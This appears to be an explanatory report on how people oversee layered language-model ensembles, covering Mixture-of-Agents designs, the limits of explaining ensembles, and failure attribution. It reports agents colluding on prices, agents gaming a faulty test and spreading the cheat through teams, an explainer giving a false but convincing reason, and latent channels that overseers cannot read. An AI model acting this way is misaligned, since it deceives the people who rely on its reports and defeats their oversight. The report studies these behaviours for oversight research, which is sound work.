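# Human oversight of layered language-model ensembles, and the limits of explaining them with other models

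## What is a layered ensemble of language models, and what does it mean to oversee one?

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary is to come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same model can answer the same question differently on a second run. As the model processes text, each stage of its computation produces a long list of numbers called an activation. Activations matter for oversight because they contain the intermediate results of the model's computation, and nobody can interpret them directly.

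A layered ensemble is a group of language models arranged so that later models work on the outputs of earlier ones to produce one final output. Organisations build such systems to get better answers, to save money or to have one model check another. Someone usually still has to answer for the result, and that person receives a single text that several models helped produce.

### Ways of combining models

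Voting is the simplest way to combine the models' answers. Each model answers separately, and the most frequent answer wins. If the models' mistakes are independent and their accuracies are known, the best rule weights each vote by log(p/(1−p)), where p is the model's chance of being right. A model that is right 90% of the time has a weight of about 2.2, so it outvotes five models that are right 60% of the time, at about 0.4 each. *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models violate the independence assumption because their answers depend strongly on one another. A vote also discards the reasons given with each answer. In the paper's experiments, a model that received the reasons along with the answers did better than a majority vote.

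Other methods run fewer models. A router predicts from the question alone which of several models will answer it well enough at an acceptable price, and only that model runs. A cascade starts with a small, cheap model and passes the question to a larger one if the first answer looks inadequate. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, sorts methods by whether they combine models before any model answers (routing), after the answers exist (voting, cascades, blending), or while the answer is being written. In the last case, the system averages the models' probabilities for each next word and feeds the chosen word back to all of them, so there are no separate drafts for a person to compare.

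In the remaining family, the models have different jobs. An agent is a language model that takes a series of steps towards a goal, often using tools such as a search engine. The AI developer Anthropic built the research feature of its Claude models around a lead agent that plans the work and creates further agents to search in parallel. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes the same arrangement in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, where the main agent writes code itself and sends out subagents that each return a condensed finding. According to the guide, critical details often disappear after several such handoffs. The guide also describes a simpler pair, in which one model writes and a second either accepts the text or returns it with comments. If the second model is told only to check that the output is good, it will approve almost anything.

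Using several agents can raise or lower costs. Such set-ups typically process three to ten times as much text as a single agent on an equivalent task, according to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*. But a lead agent can save money by handing easy work to a small model. In *Delegent*, Lin (2026) delegated jobs such as running tests and searching files, which cut spending on the expensive model by 67% on long coding tasks with no loss in performance.

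Chen and colleagues reserve the word "ensemble" for models of equal status and call an arrangement with distinct roles "collaboration". For oversight, the more useful distinction is whether a later model rewrites what earlier ones produced. Systems where this happens are layered, such as those with proposers and an aggregator, or a lead agent and its workers. Pure routing is not layered, because one model writes the answer and no other model alters it.

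### The Mixture-of-Agents design

The best-known layered design comes from *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). They observed that a model tends to give a better answer when its input includes other models' answers to the same question, even answers worse than its own. They therefore arranged models in layers, with each layer after the first receiving the previous layer's answers. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025), which studies what happens when one member argues for wrong answers, describes an ensemble by the number of models in each layer, joined by hyphens. A 3-3-1 ensemble, for example, has three models in the first layer, three in the second and one in the third.

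1. Three models, the proposers, each receive the user's request and write an answer without access to one another's work.
2. The system pastes the three answers below the original request, under a fixed instruction to combine them into one better answer. The instruction warns that some of the material may be biased or wrong and that the new answer should not simply copy it.
3. Three more models, the aggregating proposers, each receive this whole package and write a new answer. They may be the same three models as before.
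4. The system packages those three answers with the original request in the same way.
5. A single model, the aggregator, receives the second package and writes the final output.

If x₁ is the request and yᵢ is the set of answers from layer i, the next layer's input is xᵢ₊₁ = ⊕(x₁, yᵢ), where ⊕ stands for pasting the texts together under the instruction. Each layer after the first therefore receives only the request and the previous layer's answers. In a 3-3-1 ensemble, the aggregator receives the second layer's answers but not the first layer's three drafts.

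Wang and colleagues arranged six open models in three layers (6-6-1 in this notation). They tested the system on AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge (a language model that grades another model's output) compares the system's answer with one from a fixed reference model. After a correction for length, the ensemble won 65.1% of the comparisons, while GPT-4o, then the strongest single model on the benchmark, won 57.5%.

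They also compared an aggregator that picked the best draft and passed it on unchanged with one that wrote a new answer. The second did clearly better. Its answers tended to share more wording with the better drafts, so it was partly selecting, but it also combined material from different drafts. In one case a user wanted to talk about the song "Smooth". One draft mentioned that it was a collaboration between Rob Thomas and Santana, another that it spent twelve weeks at the top of the American chart, and a third described the guitar playing. The final answer included all of this and matched none of the three drafts. An overseer may therefore be unable to trace a decision to a single draft.

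Wang and colleagues nonetheless thought the design would make models easier to interpret, because everything passed between layers is in ordinary language. A person can read every draft, but it is much less clear whether reading them is enough to explain the final output.

Later work has complicated the 2024 results. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) used six answers from one strong model instead of one answer from each of six models. The win rate on the same benchmark rose from 59.1 to 65.7, with two layers in both cases. The "several models" in an ensemble may thus be one model run several times. In *When Agents Disagree*, Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026) revisited the comparison between picking one draft and blending several into a new text, using newer models and 42 open-ended tasks. When a panel of judges picked the best of three drafts, the result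 beat a single model's answer at a rate of 0.810, where 0.5 means parity. When a model blended the same kind of drafts, the rate was 0.179. The judges who picked the drafts had also graded the results, which favored picking; with independent judges, the rates were 0.611 for picking and 0.312 for blending. Picking still did better, but the study tested only one round of blending, and the 2024 design used more.

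They use a simple formula to work out when picking from several drafts beats using a single good model. Let M be the average quality of the drafts, O the expected quality of the best one, and s the skill of the selector, from 0 (picks at random) to 1 (always finds the best). The expected quality of the output is then sO + (1−s)M. If the single model would score B, somewhere between M and O, the team does better only when s exceeds (B−M)/(O−M). With drafts averaging 60, a best draft worth 80 and a single model worth 65, the selector needs a skill above 0.25. They say the formula is a modelling assumption, but it highlights the importance of the selector, the last model in the chain, which is probably where an overseer should look first.

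An aggregator's accuracy also depends on what it receives. Kim (2026), in *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, gave one aggregator 200 questions. It answered 46.5% correctly alone, 41.5% with three drafts from weaker models, and 62.0% with three drafts from stronger models. In a separate test, an aggregator scored 65.6% when it had the source documents themselves but 47.2% when it received only drafts based on them, since drafts omit information that an aggregator cannot recover without the originals.

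### What is in use in 2026

Commercial systems use the same idea, mostly with fewer layers. Perplexity, an AI search company, sells a feature that puts one question to three models and has a separate model combine the results, in effect a 3-1 ensemble, as Design Compass' *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs* (2026) reported in February. In March Microsoft added two options to the research agent in its Copilot assistant, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026). In the first, OpenAI's GPT drafts a report and Anthropic's Claude reviews and strengthens it before delivery. The second runs both models on the same question. It keeps each full report and adds a summary of where they agree and differ, according to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*. This gives the user far more to check against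 than a single blended text. Both options are part of an early-access programme.

Groups of agents have grown faster than stacks of proposers. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) listed several products that run many copies of a model on one task. Rijo's *Agent team* (2026) describes groups of agents that claim work from a shared list and message one another directly. It cites sixteen Claude agents that built a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code for a machine to run. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which 45 agents searched software for security flaws, reviewed one another's findings on a forum and submitted them to a separate arbiter agent for a final ruling.

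### A benefits claim

In this invented example, a man in part-time work applies to a public office for help with his rent. His file holds an application form, a tenancy agreement and three months of bank statements, but one payslip is missing. His savings were slightly above the limit for the benefit in one of the three months.

The office uses a 3-3-1 ensemble. In the first layer, one model recommends paying the claim, another recommends refusing it because of the savings, and the third recommends writing to the man for the payslip. In the second layer, two models recommend refusal and one recommends payment. The aggregator refuses the claim. Another model, which took no part in the decision, then writes the letter explaining the refusal and gives the savings as the reason. An official reads the letter and signs it.

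The model that writes the letter is an explainer, a model used to describe why another model, or a whole ensemble, did what it did. It may use the trace, the recorded sequence of messages and actions that led to the output. Here the trace is longer than the letter and contains the file, the instructions and seven model-written texts, all of which the official could open.

### Overseeing, understanding and explaining

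People can oversee this system before, during and after a decision. Beforehand, the office can choose which claims go to the ensemble, test it on old claims with known outcomes and settle who may overrule it. During a decision, a person can halt the process, ask for the missing payslip or refuse to sign. Afterwards, the office can hear appeals, re-examine a sample of decided claims and pay people it wrongly refused. Oversight during a decision is the most limited, since seven models can finish before an official has read the form, and the signature may be a person's only chance to step in. Anthropic similarly observes that institutions in general assume that oversight at human speed will be enough.

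Legislation has its own tests for meaningful oversight, but the working standard is that the person has the information, time, skill and authority to change the outcome, and uses them, since a signature alone provides little oversight.

None of this strictly requires the official to understand the ensemble. Understanding it here means knowing what in the file and in the chain of models produced the refusal, and what would have changed it. After a thousand claims, an official may be able to predict that a file with a missing payslip will usually end in refusal, without knowing why. The official can also correct a refusal without knowing how the models reached it, by adding up the bank statements, finding that the man qualifies and reversing the decision. But an engineer who could trace the refusal to a single sentence in the second layer may have no power to change it.

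A similar distinction applies to faithful and convincing explanations. A faithful explanation correctly states what produced the output. A convincing explanation is one that a reader finds believable, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose the ensemble refused the claim because the payslip was missing, which one second-layer model treated as a sign of hidden income, and the aggregator adopted that conclusion. The ensemble would have approved the claim if the payslip had been in the file, but lower savings would not have changed the refusal. The letter about savings is then a confabulation, a fluent statement by an explainer that is false or has no basis in what it describes. It is also convincing, because the savings really were over the limit for a month, so the official has little reason to hesitate. A faithful letter would have said that the office refused the claim because the payslip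 was missing and a model inferred hidden income from its absence. Most officials would have declined to sign that letter and asked the man for his payslip.

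## Why can a person fail to follow the whole when every part can be read?

The official in the benefits example can read the man's file and all seven model-written texts, each in plain English, and may still not know why the ensemble refused the claim. Computer scientists have worked out how far reading the members explains the decisions of much simpler ensembles. Their results are a useful starting point because they separate the difficulty of explaining the members from the difficulty that comes from combining them.

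### What the theory proves about simpler ensembles

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) examines ensembles whose members vote. Some are made of decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes/no questions. Others are made of linear models, which multiply each input by a weight, add the results and compare the total with a threshold. A person can follow a small model of either kind on paper. The paper analyzes how much computation it takes to explain a single decision by the ensemble, under several definitions of an explanation.

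One definition of an explanation is a sufficient reason, a set of input facts that guarantees the output whatever the other facts are. Formally, S is a sufficient reason for the output f(x) if f(x_S; z) = f(x) for every possible setting z of the facts outside S. The full set of input facts is always a sufficient reason, so only small ones are useful. Another definition is the smallest change, the smallest set of facts that someone could alter to flip the output. A person whose claim was refused would probably care more about the smallest change.

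Finding such explanations for ensembles is often NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly, including many timetabling and packing problems. No known method solves any NP-hard problem in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and most researchers believe that none exists. If the time doubles with each added fact, a case with 60 facts takes about a million times as long as a case with 40.

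The table gives the results for three tasks. "Hard" means NP-hard or hard in a closely related sense, and "harder" means the task would probably stay hard even for a computer that could solve NP-hard problems instantly.

| Task | One tree | A fixed, small number of trees | Many trees | One linear model | Several linear models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check that a set of facts is a sufficient reason | Fast | Fast | Hard | Fast | Hard from two models |
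| Find the smallest change | Fast | Fast | Hard | Fast | Hard from two models |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | Hard | Hard | Harder | Fast | Harder from five models |

The result for two linear models uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the amounts on a list add up to exactly a given total. In a simplified version, an applicant can tick any of 40 amounts on a form. One model approves if the ticked amounts total at least 1,000, the other approves if they total at most 1,000, and the application needs both approvals. Each rule is easy to explain alone. Together they approve only a total of exactly 1,000, and finding what would turn a refusal into an approval by checking every combination would take about a trillion checks. Other methods are faster, but no known method is fast on every list when the amounts can be very large.

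Tree ensembles are easier to explain because a computer can go through every combination of the trees' end points if there are only a few trees. With k trees of m end points each, there are mᵏ combinations. Three trees with 100 end points each give a manageable million, while ten give 10²⁰. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones where explanations matter. Making the members smaller does not remove the problem, because the difficulty comes from combining them, and explaining the ensemble stays hard even when every member has a small fixed size.

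### Three correct reasons for one refusal

An ensemble can also be confusing when an explanation is easy to compute. Suppose three simple voters decide another person's claim by majority vote. One checks whether her savings are over the limit, another whether a payslip is missing, and the third whether her tenancy agreement is unsigned. Each votes to refuse the claim if the answer is yes. All three answers are yes, so the claim is refused by three votes to none.

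Any two of these three facts guarantee the refusal. Three letters could therefore each give a different pair as the reason (savings and payslip, savings and tenancy agreement, or payslip and tenancy agreement), and all would be correct. Changing only one fact would leave the refusal in place. If the woman sends in her payslip, for example, she still loses by two votes to one. An official who tests the facts one at a time may wrongly conclude that none of them mattered.

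The number of correct reasons grows quickly with the number of voters. With five such voters there are ten smallest sufficient reasons, and with 21 there are 352,716. An explainer that gives one of them is faithful, but the reader may still not learn what to fix. Two explainers can also give different reasons and both be correct.

### Where the theory stops

The hardness results are about the worst case. Assuming, as most researchers do, that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, no method can be fast on every ensemble and every input, but many particular cases may be easy. The results also concern how hard an explanation is to compute, which doesn't directly show how hard it is for a person to understand. A person may be satisfied with a rough explanation that fails in rare cases, or baffled by an exact one that a computer found in a second.

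A more serious limit is that the gap between members and ensemble disappears for neural networks, which include language models. A computer can quickly merge several voting networks into one larger network that gives the same outputs, so explaining the ensemble cannot belong to a harder class of problem than explaining a single network, which is already hard in all the senses above. The theorems therefore give no reason to think that seven language models are harder to explain than one. They also cover only ensembles that combine outputs by voting, while an aggregator writes a new text.

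Any argument that layered ensembles are harder for a person to follow has to rest on factors the theorems leave out: how long people take to read, how models affect one another, how much outputs vary between runs, and whether the messages are in words.

### The time it takes to read everything

If each of the seven outputs in the benefits example is 800 words long and the official reads 240 words a minute, reading all of them takes 5,600 ÷ 240, or about 23 minutes a case. For 200 cases, that is about 78 hours, or roughly two full working weeks. Reading only the aggregator's output takes about 11 hours. Neither figure includes time to read the claimants' files, which the official needs to tell whether any of the outputs are right.

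Measured reading loads are similar. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user instruction set off about ten actions on average, sometimes more than 100, and produced about 2,400 words of output. Reading that takes ten minutes at 240 words a minute. The people best able to judge the work also had the most to read. In typical sessions, an instruction from an expert produced about 3,200 words, compared with roughly 600 for a novice.

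Some traces are too long for anyone to read in one sitting. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied failed runs of multi-agent systems but excluded traces longer than 200,000 characters, which would take a person more than two hours to read. Reading would often have been worthwhile, though, because in 72% of the remaining runs the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure.

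A person who reads every text learns what each model wrote, but not how much it relied on each draft it received. A 3-3-1 ensemble has twelve of these handoffs, nine into the second layer and three into the aggregator. A sentence in the final output may come from a draft, from the file or from the aggregator alone. One could test this by rerunning the ensemble with each draft left in or out, but six drafts give 64 combinations. Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* that dividing responsibility exactly among many actions soon becomes impractical.

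### Behaviour that appears only in groups

Models that behave acceptably alone can produce a bad result together. In one of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold goods in a simulated market, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. A supervisor could have read every listing without finding one that looked wrong by itself.

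In another experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were divided among them. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. With most models, groups chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of cases, although groups of the strongest model, Claude Mythos 5, did so in about 85%.

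The most detailed evidence concerns cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six commercial models, with each experiment's design and predictions registered in advance. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. Agents were told not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Honest agents could submit a correct program that failed the test, or report the problem. Agents that cheated got past the bad test, for instance with a program that deliberately gave the wrong answer on that input.

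When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' programs, each labelled as accepted or rejected by an automatic check. When the record included an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it held only honest work. These agents all ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, but the pattern held for every OpenAI model in the study. With gpt-4.1, a single accepted cheat in the record raised the rate from 9% to 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

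Catching a cheat did not stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not show whether a cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when it showed the cheat as accepted.

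Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see six neighbours' programs, and planted one cheater in each network. Where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But the spread depends on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

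A developer who tested these models one at a time would have found a cheating rate of 7% and expected a fairly honest team. A better test of single agents would have caught part of the problem, since 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when Vaid told them that the system accepts any program that passes the visible tests. But it is hard for a tester to imitate the other agents in a team. Agents copied cheats written by other agents in 48 of 84 cases, and cheats written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. The results do not show how often cheating starts in ordinary use, because all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

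A careful reviewer could have found each cheat by reading the code. The reviewer would have had more trouble working out why a previously honest agent had cheated, because the cause was a label on another agent's program.

### Different answers to the same case

An explanation of one run may not apply to the next. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave medical agents 50 simulated tasks and ran each five times with identical inputs. The agents could order tests, request drugs and refer patients. With Llama-3.1-8B at a setting that lets chance affect the choice of words, the agent placed at least one order in 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 of them it placed an order on some runs but not others, and in 28 the clinical content differed, such as the dose or the substance to be measured.

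The benchmark's pass/fail mark hid much of this. In 22 of the 43 tasks, every run failed even though the orders were materially different. Both models were small, and Bellibatlu and colleagues warn against applying their rates elsewhere. With randomness turned nearly off, the orders differed in 11 of 21 tasks for the Llama model and 3 of 20 for the other model, Qwen3-4B. With it turned off completely, the outputs on their equipment were exactly reproducible, so an office that runs its own models may be able to avoid the problem. But they cite other studies in which outputs still varied, partly because of tiny rounding differences when computers process requests in different batches.

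The variation seems to extend beyond medicine. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites earlier work in which question-answering agents took between 2.0 and 4.2 different sequences of actions per ten runs of the same task. Agents were more likely to fail when they were less consistent.

If the same file leads to refusal in 60% of runs, an official explaining why the ensemble refused the claim should add that another run might have approved it. To find out whether including the payslip would have made a difference, the official has to compare refusal rates with and without it. Telling a 60% rate from a 40% one with reasonable confidence takes roughly a hundred runs of each version. With seven models per run, answering this one question about one claim produces about 1,400 texts.

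### Messages made of numbers

Every part of the ensemble described so far can be read. Researchers are also building systems in which models exchange activations instead of text, and only the last model writes any words.

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe one such design, called LatentMAS. It works as follows:

1. The first model reads the question. Instead of choosing a word, it feeds its last activation back in as the next input, and repeats this for up to 80 steps.
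2. The system copies the numbers the model has stored about the question and about these steps into the next model's memory.
3. The next model continues in the same way from that point.
4. The last model in the chain writes the answer in words.

The design improved accuracy by up to 14.6% across nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and programming. It also ran about four times as fast as the baselines and used 71% to 84% less output text. *Latent Collaboration* used copies of the same model, but the approach can also work between different models. In *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), messages made of numbers did better than text in 33 of 36 combinations of models and tasks in one setting.

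The gains may come partly from how much text leaves out. In *Beyond tokens*, a survey of 18 such methods, Liu (2026) reports that one piece of text carries at most about 15 to 17 bits of information, while a single activation has room for more than 40,000. The extra room can hold the sender's doubts and the alternatives it considered, which a human overseer might want to see but cannot read without special tools. According to *LatentLens* (2026), errors can also pass between agents in activations without leaving a written trace.

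A receiving model may not use the information that a message can carry. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) replaced the message about each question with one the sender had produced for a different question. On a set of mathematics problems, the correct messages had raised a small model's accuracy by 15 percentage points. The wrong messages still raised it by 8.3 points, so more than half of the gain did not depend on the message being about the right question. An overseer of such a system could not read the messages, and could not infer from better results that the models were passing on relevant information.

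This is mostly a concern about future systems. As recently as October 2026, *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) described natural-language text as the only channel between agents in every deployed system of this kind, and *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) makes the same point. The methods also need access to the internals of both models, which companies that sell model access do not usually give customers. Liu expects a mixture, with text where people need to check the work and numbers between closely linked agents. In a layered ensemble, most drafts would then be numbers that people cannot read.

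### How much of this applies to systems in use

Most organisations seem to have limited how much their agents do without human intervention. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed the builders of 86 systems that were in production or on trial, and interviewed 20 teams. Among the 60 who answered the question, 68% said their system takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 used workflows in which people had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. Some said they limited the number of steps because they valued control over capability.

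This is good evidence that the typical system does not have hundreds of agents, but weaker evidence that people can follow what they oversee. The benefits ensemble, in which an official signs after seven model outputs, would fall within the ten-step limit. The survey also found that 59% of systems use more than one model, but only 22 people answered that question. Some teams used several models only to save money or to keep an old version running. The respondents came largely from the researchers' own networks and events, and their answers date from 2025.

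Newer figures show the same caution, with signs of change. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) reports interviews at twelve companies, only one of which used pipelines of several agents in production. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models. About 73% of the actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Claude made these judgements, and Anthropic could not see whether anyone checked the agents' results later.

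Half of all stretches of work in Claude Code lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Experienced users let the agent act without approval in more than 40% of sessions, about twice the rate of new users. They also interrupted it more often, so some of them were probably still watching.

People were involved in 87% of actions by the customers' agents on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that people cannot approve each action in long and complex chains.

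## Can anyone work out which model caused an outcome?

When a chain of models produces a wrong result and nobody caught the error earlier, an engineer needs to know which model to fix, and an official handling an appeal may need to know which step caused the later errors. Researchers call finding that model or step failure attribution. Since 2025 they have measured how well language models can do it, mostly by asking one to read the chain's trace.

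### The decisive error

Most of this work takes its definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. A decisive error is a step whose correction would have turned failure into success. A run may contain several such steps, and the definition then picks the earliest. If τ is the failed run and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the run that follows from correcting step t, the decisive step is

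t* = min { t : τ fails and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ succeeds }

and the responsible agent is the one that acted at t*.

Many mistakes are not decisive. Suppose a first-layer model in the benefits example misreads the man's date of birth and nothing later depends on it. Correcting the date would not change the refusal. The second-layer model's inference of hidden income from the missing payslip is decisive if the aggregator would have approved the claim without that inference.

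Researchers disagree about what should happen after the corrected step. Zhang and colleagues assume that every later step is also correct. Taken literally, this would make even a harmless early slip decisive, since correcting it and every later step produces a success. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, let the same models continue from the corrected step, even if they make more mistakes. That is closer to what an investigator wants to know, but the answer depends partly on chance because the models may respond differently on each run.

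Under the second version, there may be no decisive error. As with the three voters in the earlier example, even if all three models were wrong, correcting one may still leave two votes for refusal.

### Testing a cause by rerunning the system

The direct way to test a suspected cause is to change it and run the system again. *ReplayRCA* (2026) sets out a procedure for an agent working in a simulated environment:

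1. Replay the recorded actions up to the suspect step, and check that the environment gives exactly the same responses as before.
2. Replace the suspect action with a different one, and let the same agent continue to the end.
3. Return to the same point, repeat the original action, and let the agent continue from there too.
4. Compare how often the two versions succeed.

The third step serves as a placebo. If the benefits ensemble refuses the man's claim in 60% of runs, a rerun with one draft changed has a 40% chance of approval even if that draft made no difference. An investigator who tried it once could easily credit the change for an approval that happened by chance. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) accounts for chance similarly, by having the agent redo one step and measuring how far the distribution of outcomes shifts.

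Many systems are hard to rerun because websites change and an agent cannot take back an email it has sent. *CausalFlow* (2026) reruns programming and mathematics tasks, but for browsing tasks it uses a model's estimate of the outcome. Changing one step also changes what every later agent reads, which Xia and colleagues say can make the conclusions unstable. Each suspect step needs its own set of runs, so the computation adds up quickly.

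Most methods therefore ask a judge to read the trace and estimate what a correction would have done. *DoVer* (2025) combines this kind of judgment with replay. A model proposes a suspect step and an edit to a message or plan, and the system replays that part of the run to see whether the edit helps.

### The 2025 baseline

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When to test judges, using 184 failed attempts at real-world questions. In 126 of these, an algorithm had assembled a team of agents for the question, and the traces have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents that can, for example, browse the web and read files. Its traces have up to 130 steps.

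Three experts labelled each trace with one responsible agent and one decisive step. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, discussed those until all three agreed, and then checked one another's work. The job took them about 84 hours. They worked from the traces, sometimes visiting the websites an agent had used, and did not rerun the systems. A judge's accuracy on Who&When therefore measures how often it agrees with experts who were themselves estimating what a correction would have done.

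The researchers prompted the judge in three ways. In the all-at-once method, it reads the whole trace and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it labels a mistake. In binary search, it predicts which half of the trace contains the error and repeats this on that half until one step remains. The table gives the results for GPT-4o as the judge when it was not given the correct answer to the original question.

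| Method | Right agent, generated teams | Right step, generated teams | Right agent, hand-built system | Right step, hand-built system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.10% | 19.06% | 12.00% | 4.16% |
| All at once | 51.12% | 13.53% | 53.44% | 3.51% |
| Step by step | 26.02% | 15.31% | 32.75% | 8.77% |
| Binary search | 30.11% | 16.59% | 36.21% | 6.90% |

In the hand-built system, the best of the three methods found the step 8.77% of the time, or in about five traces. On the generated teams, all three found it less often than a random guess would. Giving the judge the correct answer to the question helped there, raising the step-by-step method's accuracy to 25.51%, but made little difference on the hand-built traces.

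The all-at-once method, which reads the whole trace, found the agent most often but the step least often. Using the whole trace to name the agent and then checking only that agent's steps raised accuracy to 12.28% on the hand-built traces. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, reached 13.79% with the step-by-step method. The all-at-once method came within five steps of the labeled step in 43% of the hand-built traces, which would save a person some reading.

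### What changed in 2026

Newer methods do much better on the same traces. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) found the right step in 32.76% of the hand-built traces and 50.00% of the generated ones, without being given the correct answers. It also used GPT-4o, so the improvement came from the method. The method starts where the failure becomes visible and works backwards through the steps that supplied information to that point. A model then marks where an error entered, where later steps passed it on and where one of them fixed it. The method also looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. Finally, it selects up to four suspect steps and asks the model which repair would have made the run succeed.

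*Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a slightly higher figure for the generated teams, 55.20%, with Claude Opus 5 as the judge. Its score on the hand-built traces was 29.31%.

Stronger models also improve results with simple prompts. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted Claude Opus 4.8 directly, and it found the right step in 39.29% of hand-built traces. This is the highest of these figures, but the study's percentages fit a test set of only 28 traces, which would mean eleven correct answers. Opus 5, a newer model, scored 35.71%, one trace fewer. Xia and colleagues reached 37.50% by training a small open model on half of the data, again with a small test set.

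Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*, compared many of these methods on all 184 traces under the same conditions, with the correct answers supplied. The best result on the hand-built traces was 36.21%, from an earlier method called RAFFLES running on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Performance depends heavily on how the judge receives the trace. With the all-at-once method from 2025, Sonnet 5.5 found the right step in only 3.45% of the hand-built traces, the same score as two smaller models.

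Judges now name the right step in roughly 30% to 40% of the hand-built traces and 50% to 55% of the generated ones. They name the right agent more often, in about 70% of the generated traces and 74% of the hand-built ones in the study by Liao and colleagues. Long traces are still difficult. On another benchmark, whose traces average 156 steps, Luo and colleagues' method did best, with 23.60%. The method follows handoffs and repeated details, such as numbers and names, back from the final result, and shows the judge mainly the steps they connect.

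When judges are wrong, they tend to blame agents near the end of the chain. Xia and colleagues found that the agents that judges most often blamed by mistake had jobs such as verification or retrieval, where an earlier error first becomes visible. These agents were also among the most frequent actual causes of failure, so there is some reason to suspect them.

A method can also score well by learning where in a trace the labelled step tends to be. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies this as the main confound in such tests and recommends reporting how far a method beats a guess based on position alone. This problem may affect another finding by Zheng and colleagues, who trained simple classifiers on the activations of small models to pick out the labelled step. With one 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier found the step in 28.57%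 of hand-built traces, while the model's own answers were right in at most 7.14%. They conclude that the model holds information that does not appear in its answers. But the classifier was trained on labelled traces, so part of its advantage may come from having learned where errors usually occur.

A successor called Who&When Pro doesn't rely on experts' labels. According to *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), its makers replay a successful run up to a certain point and then insert an error, so they know where the failure began. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) tested its method on 1,750 of the multi-agent traces and left out the single-agent ones because judges already get nearly all of those right. Much of the difficulty of attribution therefore seems to come from having several agents, at least for inserted errors.

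### Is there such a thing as "the" cause?

In all these scores, an answer is right only if it matches one labelled step. Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that many failures have several reasonable causes. They had three experts separately read 289 failed runs and mark every step that contributed to the failure, with a reason and a better action. The experts did not have to settle on one answer.

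Of the steps that at least one expert marked, 16.2% were marked by all three experts, 27.8% by two, and 56.1% by only one. In one example, an expert expected the agents to search the web first, while another thought it acceptable to start by writing code, so they saw the run going wrong at different steps.

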